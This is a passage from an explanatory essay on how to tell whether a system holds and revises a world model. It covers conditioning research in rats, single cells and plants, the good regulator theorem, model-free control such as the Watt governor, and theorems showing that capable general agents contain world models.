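The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains the difference. After ten pairings with the shock, the noise has a strength of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. When the light is added, the animal already expects the shock almost fully, so the error is about 0.03 and the light gains less than 0.01. In the control group both signals start at zero, so the light gains 0.30 on the first trial. The results differ because the error in the rule depends on everything the animal expects, including what it expects because of the noise.

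The rule also predicts the reverse effect. A signal that has come to mean "no shock" has a negative strength. If that strength is −0.5 and a shock follows the signal and a light together, the error is 1.5, and the light should gain 0.45 instead of 0.30. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026) includes this effect, called superconditioning, among the well-supported findings, although only a limited number of experiments have demonstrated it.

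Another explanation of blocking is the comparator hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the rats do learn that the light comes before the shock, but they respond to a signal only if it predicts the shock better than the signals that accompanied it. If so, weakening the rats' fear of the noise afterwards should make them more afraid of the light, even if the light is not paired with the shock again. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, their fear of the light should not increase, because the light never gained much associative strength.

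Blocking is also harder to obtain than its reputation would lead one to expect. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) report 15 experiments on rodents that did not produce a robust effect, although their procedures were close or identical to published ones. The last experiment exactly replicated a successful study and used enough animals to detect the effect. They suggest that journals' preference for positive results may have made blocking look more reliable than it is. Soto replied, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, that current theories already predict that blocking depends on the details of the procedure, and which details matter.

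A consortium of 21 specialists has since graded such findings by how reproducible and general they are, according to the University of Bonn's *New Preprint on 94 Empirical Benchmarks for Associative Learning Models* (2025). Bach Lab gives blocking an A, the second of four grades, and notes that the opposite effect sometimes appears for reasons researchers have not fully identified. Bach's *Associative Learning Benchmarks* explains that an A requires demonstrations in more than one laboratory and in at least one non-human species. When experimenters do find blocking, it is good evidence that existing expectations affect what an animal learns. Failing to find it in an unfamiliar creature would mean little, given how often it fails to appear in rats.

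### What an association leaves out

A system that followed the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly would correct its expectations after every error but would still lack the world model that the test requires. The rule gives each signal a single number for how strongly the animal expects the outcome. That number does not represent what the outcome is like, when it will come or what else it might lead to. It also does not represent any effect of the animal's own actions, since in a Pavlovian experiment the outcome arrives whatever the animal does.

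If an experimenter changes the value of the food or shock after training, animals often change their response to the signal that predicted it, which suggests that they have stored something about the outcome. Bach Lab gives this finding the highest grade, AA, and describes it as universal. These experiments are the Pavlovian counterpart of the devaluation experiments with levers.

The rule also does not explain sensory preconditioning. Suppose an animal repeatedly sees a light followed by a tone, and later hears the tone followed by a shock. It will then tend to fear the light, although the light was never followed by a shock. The rule assigns the light a strength of zero, because when the light appeared there was no shock and the animal expected none. The animal seems to have linked the light to the tone and the tone to the shock. A system that can join separately learned steps is closer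 to having a world model. Bach Lab gives the effect an A, but notes some exceptions.

An animal can also revise what it expects without erasing what it learned before. If it learns to fear a tone in one room, and then hears the tone many times without a shock in a second room, the fear fades. Much of the fear returns when the animal goes back to the first room. Under the rule, the association should have shrunk towards zero and stayed there. The animal seems to have kept the old association and added an exception for the second room. An observer who saw only the return of the fear might wrongly conclude that the animal had revised nothing.

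### Learning in single cells

For much of the twentieth century, biologists accepted that single cells could habituate but doubted that they could form associations. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) argues that biologists dismissed some experiments too quickly. It revisits Beatrice Gelber's work on conditioning in the single-celled *Paramecium* and suggests that her critics' objections should now be interpreted differently.

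*Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979) reports an experiment with the kind of control group that claims of learning need. The cells received a vibration followed by an electric shock. At first only the shock made them jerk backwards and spin, but with training they increasingly did so during the vibration. Control cells, which received the vibrations and shocks separately, did not show a sustained increase. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that an experiment with the same species, vibration and shock did not rule out a general increase in sensitivity. The control cells' results are evidence against that explanation, but those cells might have learned that vibration meant safety, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

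More recent experiments have used amoebae. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, the signal was an electric field and the important event was exposure to a peptide that attracts the cells. After encountering both together, amoebae moved in a new pattern that lasted 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* extended the work to more than 2,000 cells and found similar patterns in all three species tested.

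The pattern may wear off because the amoebae forget it, so its loss does not show that they revised anything. An experimenter could find out by giving one group of trained cells the field repeatedly without the peptide, leaving a second group undisturbed for the same time, and then testing both. If the first group lost the new pattern sooner, the missing peptide probably contributed. A third group that received the field and the peptide separately would show whether the field alone had weakened the response.

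In 2026, Samuel Gershman and colleagues gave *Stentor* cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Refractor reports in *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* that the cells contracted readily to the weak tap after the first ten pairs, but that this response weakened as the pairs continued. An association between the taps would produce the initial rise. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict the later fall when the signal remains reliable, so the cells were probably also habituating. A strong tap could also make a cell more sensitive to any tap, so the rise is evidence of association only if it is smaller in cells that receive the same taps unpaired.

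UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* habituates with molecular machinery like that of neurons. But Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) found in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* that two drugs that impair protein production made the cells habituate faster, contrary to the drugs' effects in animals. Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, offers the explanation that the cell stores its memory by tagging proteins it already has, and could devote more resources to tagging when it wasn't making new ones. Shared molecules don't show what kind of learning a cell is capable of, because neurons use them for both habituation and more complex learning.

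A failure to find conditioning can be just as hard to interpret, even in an animal with a brain. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) describes attempts to condition the worms using historical and modern methods. In one experiment, 18 worms received dim ultraviolet light followed by a shock. Over five blocks of training, their responses to the light changed by an average of −0.07 per block, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.08. The researchers had chosen the stimuli to suit the worms' senses and still saw no learning. Psychologists designed these procedures for rats and pigeons, and a single cell differs from those animals much more than a flatworm does. The organisers of a workshop listed on McGivernLab's *Events* page consider it unresolved whether the procedures can be applied straightforwardly to microorganisms.

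### Slowing down for an event that doesn't come

Some cells seem to learn when to expect an event without a warning signal. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues reported that the slime mould *Physarum*, after a series of cold pulses, slowed down when the next pulse was due, even though no pulse came.

*Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus* (Mueller, Martin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same ability in a smaller and faster cell. The fluid inside *Amoeba proteus* normally streams in the direction the cell is moving, and blue light slows the flow. The researchers exposed 21 amoebae, one at a time, to four periods of blue light lasting 10 or 20 seconds, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between them. They then left each cell in the dark and measured the flow at the next three times the light would have come on.

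At the first of these times, the median speed fell from 23.3 to 16.2 micrometres per second, then rose to 20.5. This drop of about 30% was roughly half the size of the drops during real light, which ranged from 59% to 68%. The speed did not drop significantly at the second or third time.

Mueller and colleagues also counted how many cells slowed by more than 20%. Of the 21 cells, 19 did so at the first missed light, and six did so at all three missed lights. This measure is lenient, because it compares a cell's slowest three seconds with its typical speed just before. Eight cells also met it during the second stretch of undisturbed flow at the start of the experiment, as many as at the second missed light, so only the first missed light provides clear evidence of anticipation. The people measuring the flow could not be blinded to which part of the experiment they were looking at.

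An internal rhythm could explain this result. If regular pulses pull a chemical rhythm into step with them, the rhythm may continue for a cycle or so after the pulses stop. *Physarum* contracts rhythmically anyway, but *Amoeba proteus* does not, so the source of its rhythm is less obvious. Still, the dark periods were short enough for many chemical processes to span them.

The amoeba's normal flow at the second missed light doesn't show that it stopped expecting light after the first, because a fading rhythm would produce the same result. A better experiment would train cells on one interval, switch them to another, and then leave them in the dark. If they slowed at the new interval, they would have replaced an outdated expectation, even if the mechanism was only a rhythm with an adjustable period. They would still be predicting an event that their own behaviour doesn't affect.

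### Peas in a maze

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported in *Learning by Association in Plants* that garden peas can form associations. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes and trained them for three days. During training, a fan blew before a light came on. The fan and light were in the same arm for some plants and in opposite arms for others. When a plant had grown far enough to enter one of the arms, the fan ran alone. It influenced which arm the trained plants grew into, but had no effect on untrained plants. Using both arrangements was an important control, because a plant that merely grew towards or away from moving air would do so after either kind of training.

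In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), Markel repeated the experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020) that Markel's procedure was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel answered in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) that the differences between the two set-ups could not explain the failure to replicate. Older research gives the original result little support. *Debunking a myth* reports that a review of plant conditioning experiments, mostly from the 1960s, found mixed results and that nobody had replicated the positive ones.

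*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) suggests that disputes about plant intelligence are more about how to interpret the evidence than about the evidence itself. The pea experiments are an exception, because the effect itself is in doubt, but the description fits other cases well. Thale cress changes its defences in response to the vibrations of an insect's chewing, but not to other vibrations. Dodder, a parasitic plant, finds its hosts by the chemicals they give off. Nobody disputes these abilities, but a plant could have inherited them fully formed. To show revision, an experimenter would have to make the chemicals that usually indicate a host misleading and see whether the same dodder plant stopped following them.

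### Revision by natural selection

Many microbes also respond to signs of what is coming. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues in 2008, and Amir Mitchell and colleagues in 2009, described microbes that adjust their gene activity before their environment changes. Suppose a bacterium's ancestors nearly always met one sugar shortly before another. A cell that starts making the enzymes for the second sugar when it detects the first will have an advantage. Someone who watched only this cell might think it had learned the response through conditioning, because it prepares for one event when another occurs.

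If the experimenter now supplies the first sugar without the second, a cell that learned the sequence in its own lifetime should gradually stop preparing for the second, while a cell that inherited the response will keep wasting energy on enzymes it can't use. Its descendants may still lose the response eventually, because mutants that don't prepare will grow faster and outnumber the others.

An experimenter can't distinguish these two processes by measuring a whole culture, because the average response declines in both. The experimenter has to follow individual cells, or check whether the cells at the end differ genetically from those at the start. The population has changed because its members' preparations failed, but no cell has compared a prediction with an outcome. If the boundary encloses a single bacterium, that bacterium doesn't meet the test's revision condition, whether or not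 evolution is itself a kind of intelligence.

Lifetimes and generations are not always easy to separate in microbes. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes research in which bacteria stored memories of past conditions across generations. If a dividing cell passes on an altered chemical state along with unaltered genes, its descendants can behave differently without any selection. An observer might then do better to treat the whole line of descent as the system, because a change that began in one cell may become visible only in its descendants.

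### Three classes of information processing

Conditioning experiments require knowing what the subject can sense and what matters to it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Brett Kagan and colleagues, proposes a criterion that requires less of this knowledge. The criterion depends on how a system turns its input *I* into a response *R*, and on whether the rule for doing so changes.

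A Class I system has no memory. It may strengthen or weaken the input and add some noise ε, but it doesn't change the input in kind:

*R*(*t*) = α(*t*) × *I*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

The strengthening factor α (unrelated to the learning rate above) may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. Someone who knew α could recover the input from the response, apart from the noise. An amplifier with a volume knob works this way.

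In a Class II system, a fixed operation **T** transforms the input in a way that nobody can reverse:

*R*(*t*) = **T**[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*)

The response may also depend on past inputs, as long as the way the system combines them stays the same. In a Class III system the operation itself changes, according to a rule **G** that takes account of the system's own responses:

**T**(*t*+1) = **G**(**T**(*t*), *R*(*t*))

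Kagan and colleagues consider Class III processing necessary for agency but not sufficient. They illustrate the difference between Class II and Class III with simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. An ordinary memristor belongs to Class II because it has a memory but always follows the same law. A modified version belongs to Class III because it adjusts its sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its past activity.

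To detect the difference from outside, they fed each device a wave that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured its sensitivity in overlapping four-second windows. The ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the modified version's rose as the wave sped up. This measurement alone doesn't prove that the rule changed, because a fixed filter can also pass fast waves more strongly than slow ones. Their simulation with a repeating square wave is more convincing, because the modified memristor's output drifted from cycle to cycle even though every cycle of the input was the same.

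An observer could try this on an unfamiliar system without knowing its goals, but the change they detect can be much simpler than revising a model. The rule **G** contains no prediction and no comparison with an outcome, so a system can belong to Class III without predicting anything. Kagan and colleagues say the modified memristor, for example, adapts without learning. It raises or lowers its own sensitivity, as a habituating cell does.

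The line between the upper two classes also depends on what counts as part of the rule. An ordinary memristor's resistance changes with its history, and the paper treats this as memory because the equations governing the change stay fixed. But fixed equations also govern the modified memristor's sensitivity, so one could call that memory too. The same question arises for the DeepMind network that showed the model-based pattern after training had ended. It is a recurrent neural network, a type the paper lists under Class III, although by then only its activity could change, much like an ordinary memristor's resistance. This dependence on what one counts as the rule fits poorly with the paper's rejection of the view that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference.

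The thermostat is an even simpler test of the scheme. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches fully on or fully off. Class II fits the paper's own definitions better. Class I requires that the temperature can be recovered from the thermostat's signal, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees sends the same signal at 15 degrees as at 17. Many thermostats also switch on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch off, so their response at temperatures in between depends on what happened before. The thermostat in the paper's simulation avoids these complications only because a timer switches it, regardless of its input.

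A thermostat that records how long the room takes to warm up is harder to classify. The paper states that a thermostat remains in Class I even if it adjusts its own threshold. But suppose this one predicts that the room will need 40 minutes, the room takes 60, and the thermostat raises its estimate by 0.3 of the error, to 46 minutes. The next morning it starts the boiler six minutes earlier. Its earlier response has changed its rule for turning a temperature and a time of day into a signal, as the paper's equations require of Class III. It has also predicted an effect of its own action and revised the prediction by a fraction of the error, which nobody has yet shown in a conditioned amoeba or *Stentor*.

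## Does acting well require a world model?

An experimenter has to know what an animal can sense and what it wants to condition a flatworm or devalue a rat's food, but competence is easier to observe. If every system that acts well had to have a world model, an observer who saw an unfamiliar creature reliably act well could conclude that it met the test's model condition without designing an experiment. Since 1970, researchers have proved several theorems that acting well requires a model. How much each theorem establishes depends on how it defines "model" and "acting well".

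### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that successfully controls a system must model it. They thought this would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis. A brain that keeps its owner alive is a regulator, so it would have to model its environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator makes a response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the state includes the flight of the bird, the response comes from the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator follows a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the outcome vary as little as possible. They measure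 the variation by its entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs:

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*)

Suppose a heating controller chooses medium on some freezing nights and high on others, and the two settings produce different room temperatures. It could make the temperature more uniform by always choosing the setting that produces whichever of the two is already more common overall. A regulator that has minimised the entropy of its outcomes therefore never varies its response to the same state in a way that changes the outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a case with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five-sixths of the time and another one-sixth, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always makes the better choice, the entropy falls to zero.

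A perfect regulator could choose randomly between responses that have the same outcome, such as switching on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each state, so *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. They call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping *h*".

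This is much less than a world model. As Richens and colleagues point out, the function *h* can be constant. If a cellar stays at the right temperature only when its heater is off, whatever the weather, the best regulator is a switch stuck off, which satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a living room to 350°F (177°C) would achieve it.

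Conant and Ashby recognised some of these difficulties. They compared several kinds of model, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and conceded that one might make almost any claim about models true by adjusting the definition. They also noted that an unnecessarily complex regulator can succeed just as well without being a model, so the title of their paper overstates their theorem.

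John Wentworth explains a further problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The theorem's proof gives the regulator complete knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to work out. A device that passed on its input unchanged would count as a model. Wentworth then describes conditions under which a regulator would need a model. For example, a driver might read the traffic reports at home, write a note to take with her, and learn only in the car which errand she has to run. Whenever two traffic situations call for different routes on at least one possible errand, her note has to distinguish between them. If she also keeps the note as short as possible, it will contain only the information needed to make those distinctions.

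Wentworth proves that such a note is equivalent to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after reading the same reports. The driver needs this information because she doesn't yet know her goal. The result applies only to perfect decision-makers that store as little as possible, so it covers no real animal. The note also describes how things are now, so it would be a world model in the test's sense only if the state it described included what the driver's actions would do.

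### Control without a model

Meanwhile, roboticists and philosophers were collecting examples of successful control that seemed to involve no model. Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) explains that each robot ran several simple processes in parallel, each connected directly to its sensors and motors, with no central system that built a picture of the surroundings and planned with it. One robot, Herbert, roamed the corridors and collected empty cans, although its processes sent each other no messages. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look for a desk whenever it needs to avoid one doesn't need to store the desk's position.

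Critics thought Brooks was rejecting every kind of representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical article with the same title as his paper, quotes his reply: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." His robots are therefore evidence that a system can act without a complete, central model, at least for a small number of fixed tasks, but weaker evidence that it can act without any information about its surroundings.

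In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a simpler example, the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. As it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a new valve setting, but the governor performs none of these steps. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work more like a governor than like a computer, though he did not claim that the governor thinks.

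William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He and van Gelder may have meant different things by "representation". Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the present speed. Nothing in the governor represents what the speed would become if the valve opened further, so it has no world model in the test's sense. By Conant and Ashby's definition, however, the governor is a model of the engine, because the valve setting depends on the engine's speed. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor using active inference, a theory in which systems act to make their predictions come true, but that kind of model might exist only in the description of the governor.

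People also use shortcuts of this kind. A fielder trying to catch a high ball could estimate its speed and direction, calculate where it will land and run there. Instead, she can watch the ball as it comes down and adjust her running so that she always sees it at the same angle above the horizon. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls this the gaze heuristic. If the ball is at height *h* and its horizontal distance from her is *d*, the angle θ satisfies

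tan θ = *h* / *d*

Suppose the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away, so she sees it at 45 degrees. To keep that angle, she must be 5 metres away when it has fallen to 5 metres, and 1 metre away when it has fallen to 1 metre. The distance reaches zero as the ball reaches the ground. She doesn't have to allow for wind or spin in advance, because she corrects for their effects as she runs.

The fielder can catch the ball without predicting where it will land. But if she relied only on this rule, she couldn't tell a teammate where to stand, or decide to let the ball bounce and meet it afterwards. The governor is even more limited, since someone would have to rebuild or readjust it to make the engine run at a different speed. These examples show that a system can do one thing well without a world model, but not that it could pursue many different goals without one.

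### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues addressed that question. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The transition function, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), never changes.

They build goals out of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies which states or actions would satisfy it, and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Like the maintenance robot's goal, a goal can include ordered steps and alternatives. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative. If a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to its charger, its goal has two alternatives with three sub-goals each, so *n* = 3.

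The theorem applies to an agent that performs well enough on every goal up to some depth. Its chance of success on each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Failing at a goal that is nearly impossible for any agent therefore does not count against it.

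Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | *n* = 101 | *n* = 1,001 | *n* = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

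An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. If it maintains this rate on deep enough goals, its policy must still contain an accurate model. The theorem makes no assumption about what the agent is made of or how it learned.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error bound at *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, five times the probability. The agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. Its model has to cover the rarer consequences of its actions only if it succeeds more often or can handle deeper goals.

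### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever in a certain room opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent must pull the lever ten times, returning to the room each time. Before it starts, it must bet either that the door will open at most *r* times or that it will open more than *r* times. It commits to a bet by its first action, such as stepping left or right.

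The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of each result is easy to calculate:

| *r* | At most *r* openings | More than *r* openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most 4 |

An optimal agent changes its choice between *r* = 2 and *r* = 3, which it would do only if the probability of the door opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36. An observer who knows only the agent's first step for each value of *r* has therefore learned roughly what the lever does. With 100 pulls, the change would come between *r* = 29 and *r* = 30, which narrows the range to between 0.296 and 0.306. By asking similar questions about every state, action and next state, the observer can reconstruct the whole transition function.

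Each pull adds two sub-goals: returning to pull the lever and getting the required result. The opening commitment adds one more, so a goal with *N* pulls has depth 2*N* + 1. The agent therefore has to handle deep goals before its choices reveal much.

An imperfect agent gives less precise answers. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. In the table, this allows either choice at *r* = 2 and *r* = 3, but not at *r* = 1 or *r* = 4. The agent might therefore first choose "at most *r*" one step too early or too late. More pulls compensate for this because they widen the gap between the chances of the two results on either side of the changeover.

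### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. A program then gave the agents goals of different depths and estimated the transition probabilities from their choices.

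After 500 steps of exploration, the average error was 0.171 with the shallowest goals and 0.155 with the deepest. After 10,000 steps, those errors were 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption that δ is below 1 for every goal, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. For the agents with the most exploration, increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' mistaken beliefs about the environment, which more questions could not remove.

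These agents were model-based, although the program that queried them had access only to their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an imperfect agent, but not that an agent trained without a model would develop one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that a model isn't necessary for "myopic" agents, whose goals all have to come true at the next step. For each goal, such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. Even if the agent is perfect, an observer who sees only its choices can't rule out any value for any transition probability. This is because the same choices would also be perfect in a world where all actions had the same effects, since no choice could then be a mistake. In such a world, any given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

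This explains why the governor and the fielder don't need a model. The governor responds only to the engine's current speed. Catching a ball takes several seconds, but the gaze heuristic turns it into a series of immediate goals, each to bring the ball back to the same angle. If a long task can be broken into steps like these, success at it is not evidence of a world model.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that pursues only one distant goal, however well, because the method relies on changing the goal and seeing how the agent's choice changes. *Portia* can take a long detour to reach its prey, but this is far from the range of goals that the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals might have come under pressure to acquire world models because they had to succeed at varied tasks on the first attempt or die. If so, the pressure would depend on the variety of an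 animal's tasks as well as their difficulty.

### Random choices, simpler goals and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random. The observer now needs to know how often the agent would take each first step. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would always have at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing. With *N* attempts, the error is at most

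√( 2P(1 − P)*L* / *N* ) + 2*L* / (3*N*) + 1 / *N*, where *L* = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.113 with 50 attempts and 0.029 with 500, compared with 0.068 and 0.022 for an agent that does not randomise. Choosing at random can therefore hide some, but not all, of what an agent knows.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the lever example, "at most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 sequences of results, and the agent would have to accept any of them. Each of Cifuentes's bets compares only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. If the door opens with probability 0.3, one opening is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). An agent whose choices reflect both comparisons shows that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. The theorem therefore applies to agents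 with a considerably narrower range of abilities than the original required.

Another extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, good performance still requires its policy to contain the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually return to the right room and pull the lever as often as it needs to, without knowing that it has done so. It needs to know the transition probabilities only for the opening bet. If the goals referred to what the agent could observe, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if delay were harmful, as it is for a creature that can starve.

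### Average performance and memory

A real agent may be hopeless at a few goals and good at the rest. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore replaced the requirement on every goal with one on average performance. Suppose the better side of a bet succeeds with probability 0.5 + *m* and the worse side with 0.5 − *m*. If the agent picks the worse side with probability *w*, the fraction of the achievable success that it loses is

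δ = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*)

At *r* = 3 in the lever example, *m* is 0.15, so δ is about 0.46 × *w*. An agent that loses 5% of the achievable success on this bet therefore picks the wrong side about 11% of the time. On a nearly even bet, mistakes barely reduce success, so an agent could do well without knowing which side was better. When Nayebi averages over all the bets, part of the error in the recovered model shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The rest depends on the average failure rate, and more attempts do not remove it. Since the guarantee concerns an average, the model may still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

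For agents that see only part of their surroundings, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. These avoid the oddity in Cifuentes's result, because the agent can see whether it has won. A choice between "this will happen" and "this won't" reveals only whether the agent treats the event as more or less likely than not. To find out how likely, the observer can offer a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. If the agent prefers the bet to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one, it treats the event's probability as between 65% and 75%.

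Nayebi also proved that good performance can require memory. Suppose the driver with the old satellite navigator reaches a junction that looks the same whether she found the bridge open or closed the day before. Going straight on will get her to market with probability 0.9 if the bridge was open and 0.1 if it was closed. A navigator that has kept no record of the previous day must give the same answer in both cases. If it always sends her straight on, it loses nothing when the bridge was open, but loses eight-ninths of the achievable success when the bridge was closed. Its average loss is about 44% if the two cases are equally common. Any system that does better must have something in its memory that distinguishes the two histories.

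What a system must know depends on which bets it faces. In a post with the same title as the paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi says that a thermostat need not have a world model, because it has no long-term goals. The recovered model gives the probability of each result if the agent takes a certain action, but it doesn't show what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. For example, a driver may know that each of two roads is clear on half of all mornings without knowing whether the second tends to be clear when the first is blocked.

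Nayebi also shows that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same set of bets and remember nothing they don't need, their memories must draw the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. This would apply to an alien mind as much as to a machine if it faced the same tasks. An observer has little reason to assume that it did.

### From the theorems to the test

If intelligence means being able to achieve a wide range of goals well, these results support including a model condition in the test. In the environments they cover, any system that could achieve a wide range of deep goals would meet the condition, so the condition would not wrongly exclude it. The theorems are harder to use for detecting intelligence, because an observer would first have to establish that the system was competent at many goals, which would already be good evidence that it was intelligent.

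The methods for recovering a model also need an agent that accepts goals from someone else. An experimenter could give a bet about levers to a robot that follows instructions, but not to a wild spider, which pursues its own goals. She might train an animal to bet for food, as long as she knew that it wanted the food and understood the bet. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require the agent to be right about the world. If its choices are nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same questions will reveal those beliefs, including any mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used as evidence that the agent has one.

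None of this shows that a capable agent must revise its model. Richens and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities never change, so an agent that started with an accurate model would never need to correct it. Conant and Ashby consider a system whose statistics change slowly, and conclude that the best regulator would have to change too. They don't say that the regulator's own errors would have to cause the change. In a separate 2024 paper, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. That result leaves open how the agent would discover that its model had become wrong.

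Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closer to requiring revision. If we treat the bridge's closures as a hidden state that changes according to fixed rules, a system that bets well must let yesterday's failed crossing affect today's prediction. This would look like revision to an observer, but the theorem only requires the system to remember that the bridge was closed, whether or not it had predicted otherwise. The theorem also doesn't cover a change in the rules, such as the council deciding to close the bridge every winter.

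The theorems show that an observer can recover a model from an agent's policy, but not that the agent uses one, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. If the observer asks about ten attempts at each, with *r* running from 0 to 9, there are 20,000 bets. An engineer could calculate all the answers in advance and store them in a table, along with fewer than 400 directions for getting from one state to another. A machine that looked up its actions in this table would perform perfectly on every bet, and the observer could reconstruct the transition probabilities from its choices. The machine would meet the test's model condition without ever predicting what its actions would do.

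## Is the model in the system or in the observer's description of it?

A machine that looks up its bets in a table does not explicitly store transition probabilities, but an observer can work them out from its choices. The table may contain them in a scattered form, or the observer may have introduced the model by deciding to treat the stored answers as bets. If models exist only in observers' descriptions, we learn nothing about the system from the test's model condition, and whether an unfamiliar system passes depends on who observes it.

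### The intentional stance

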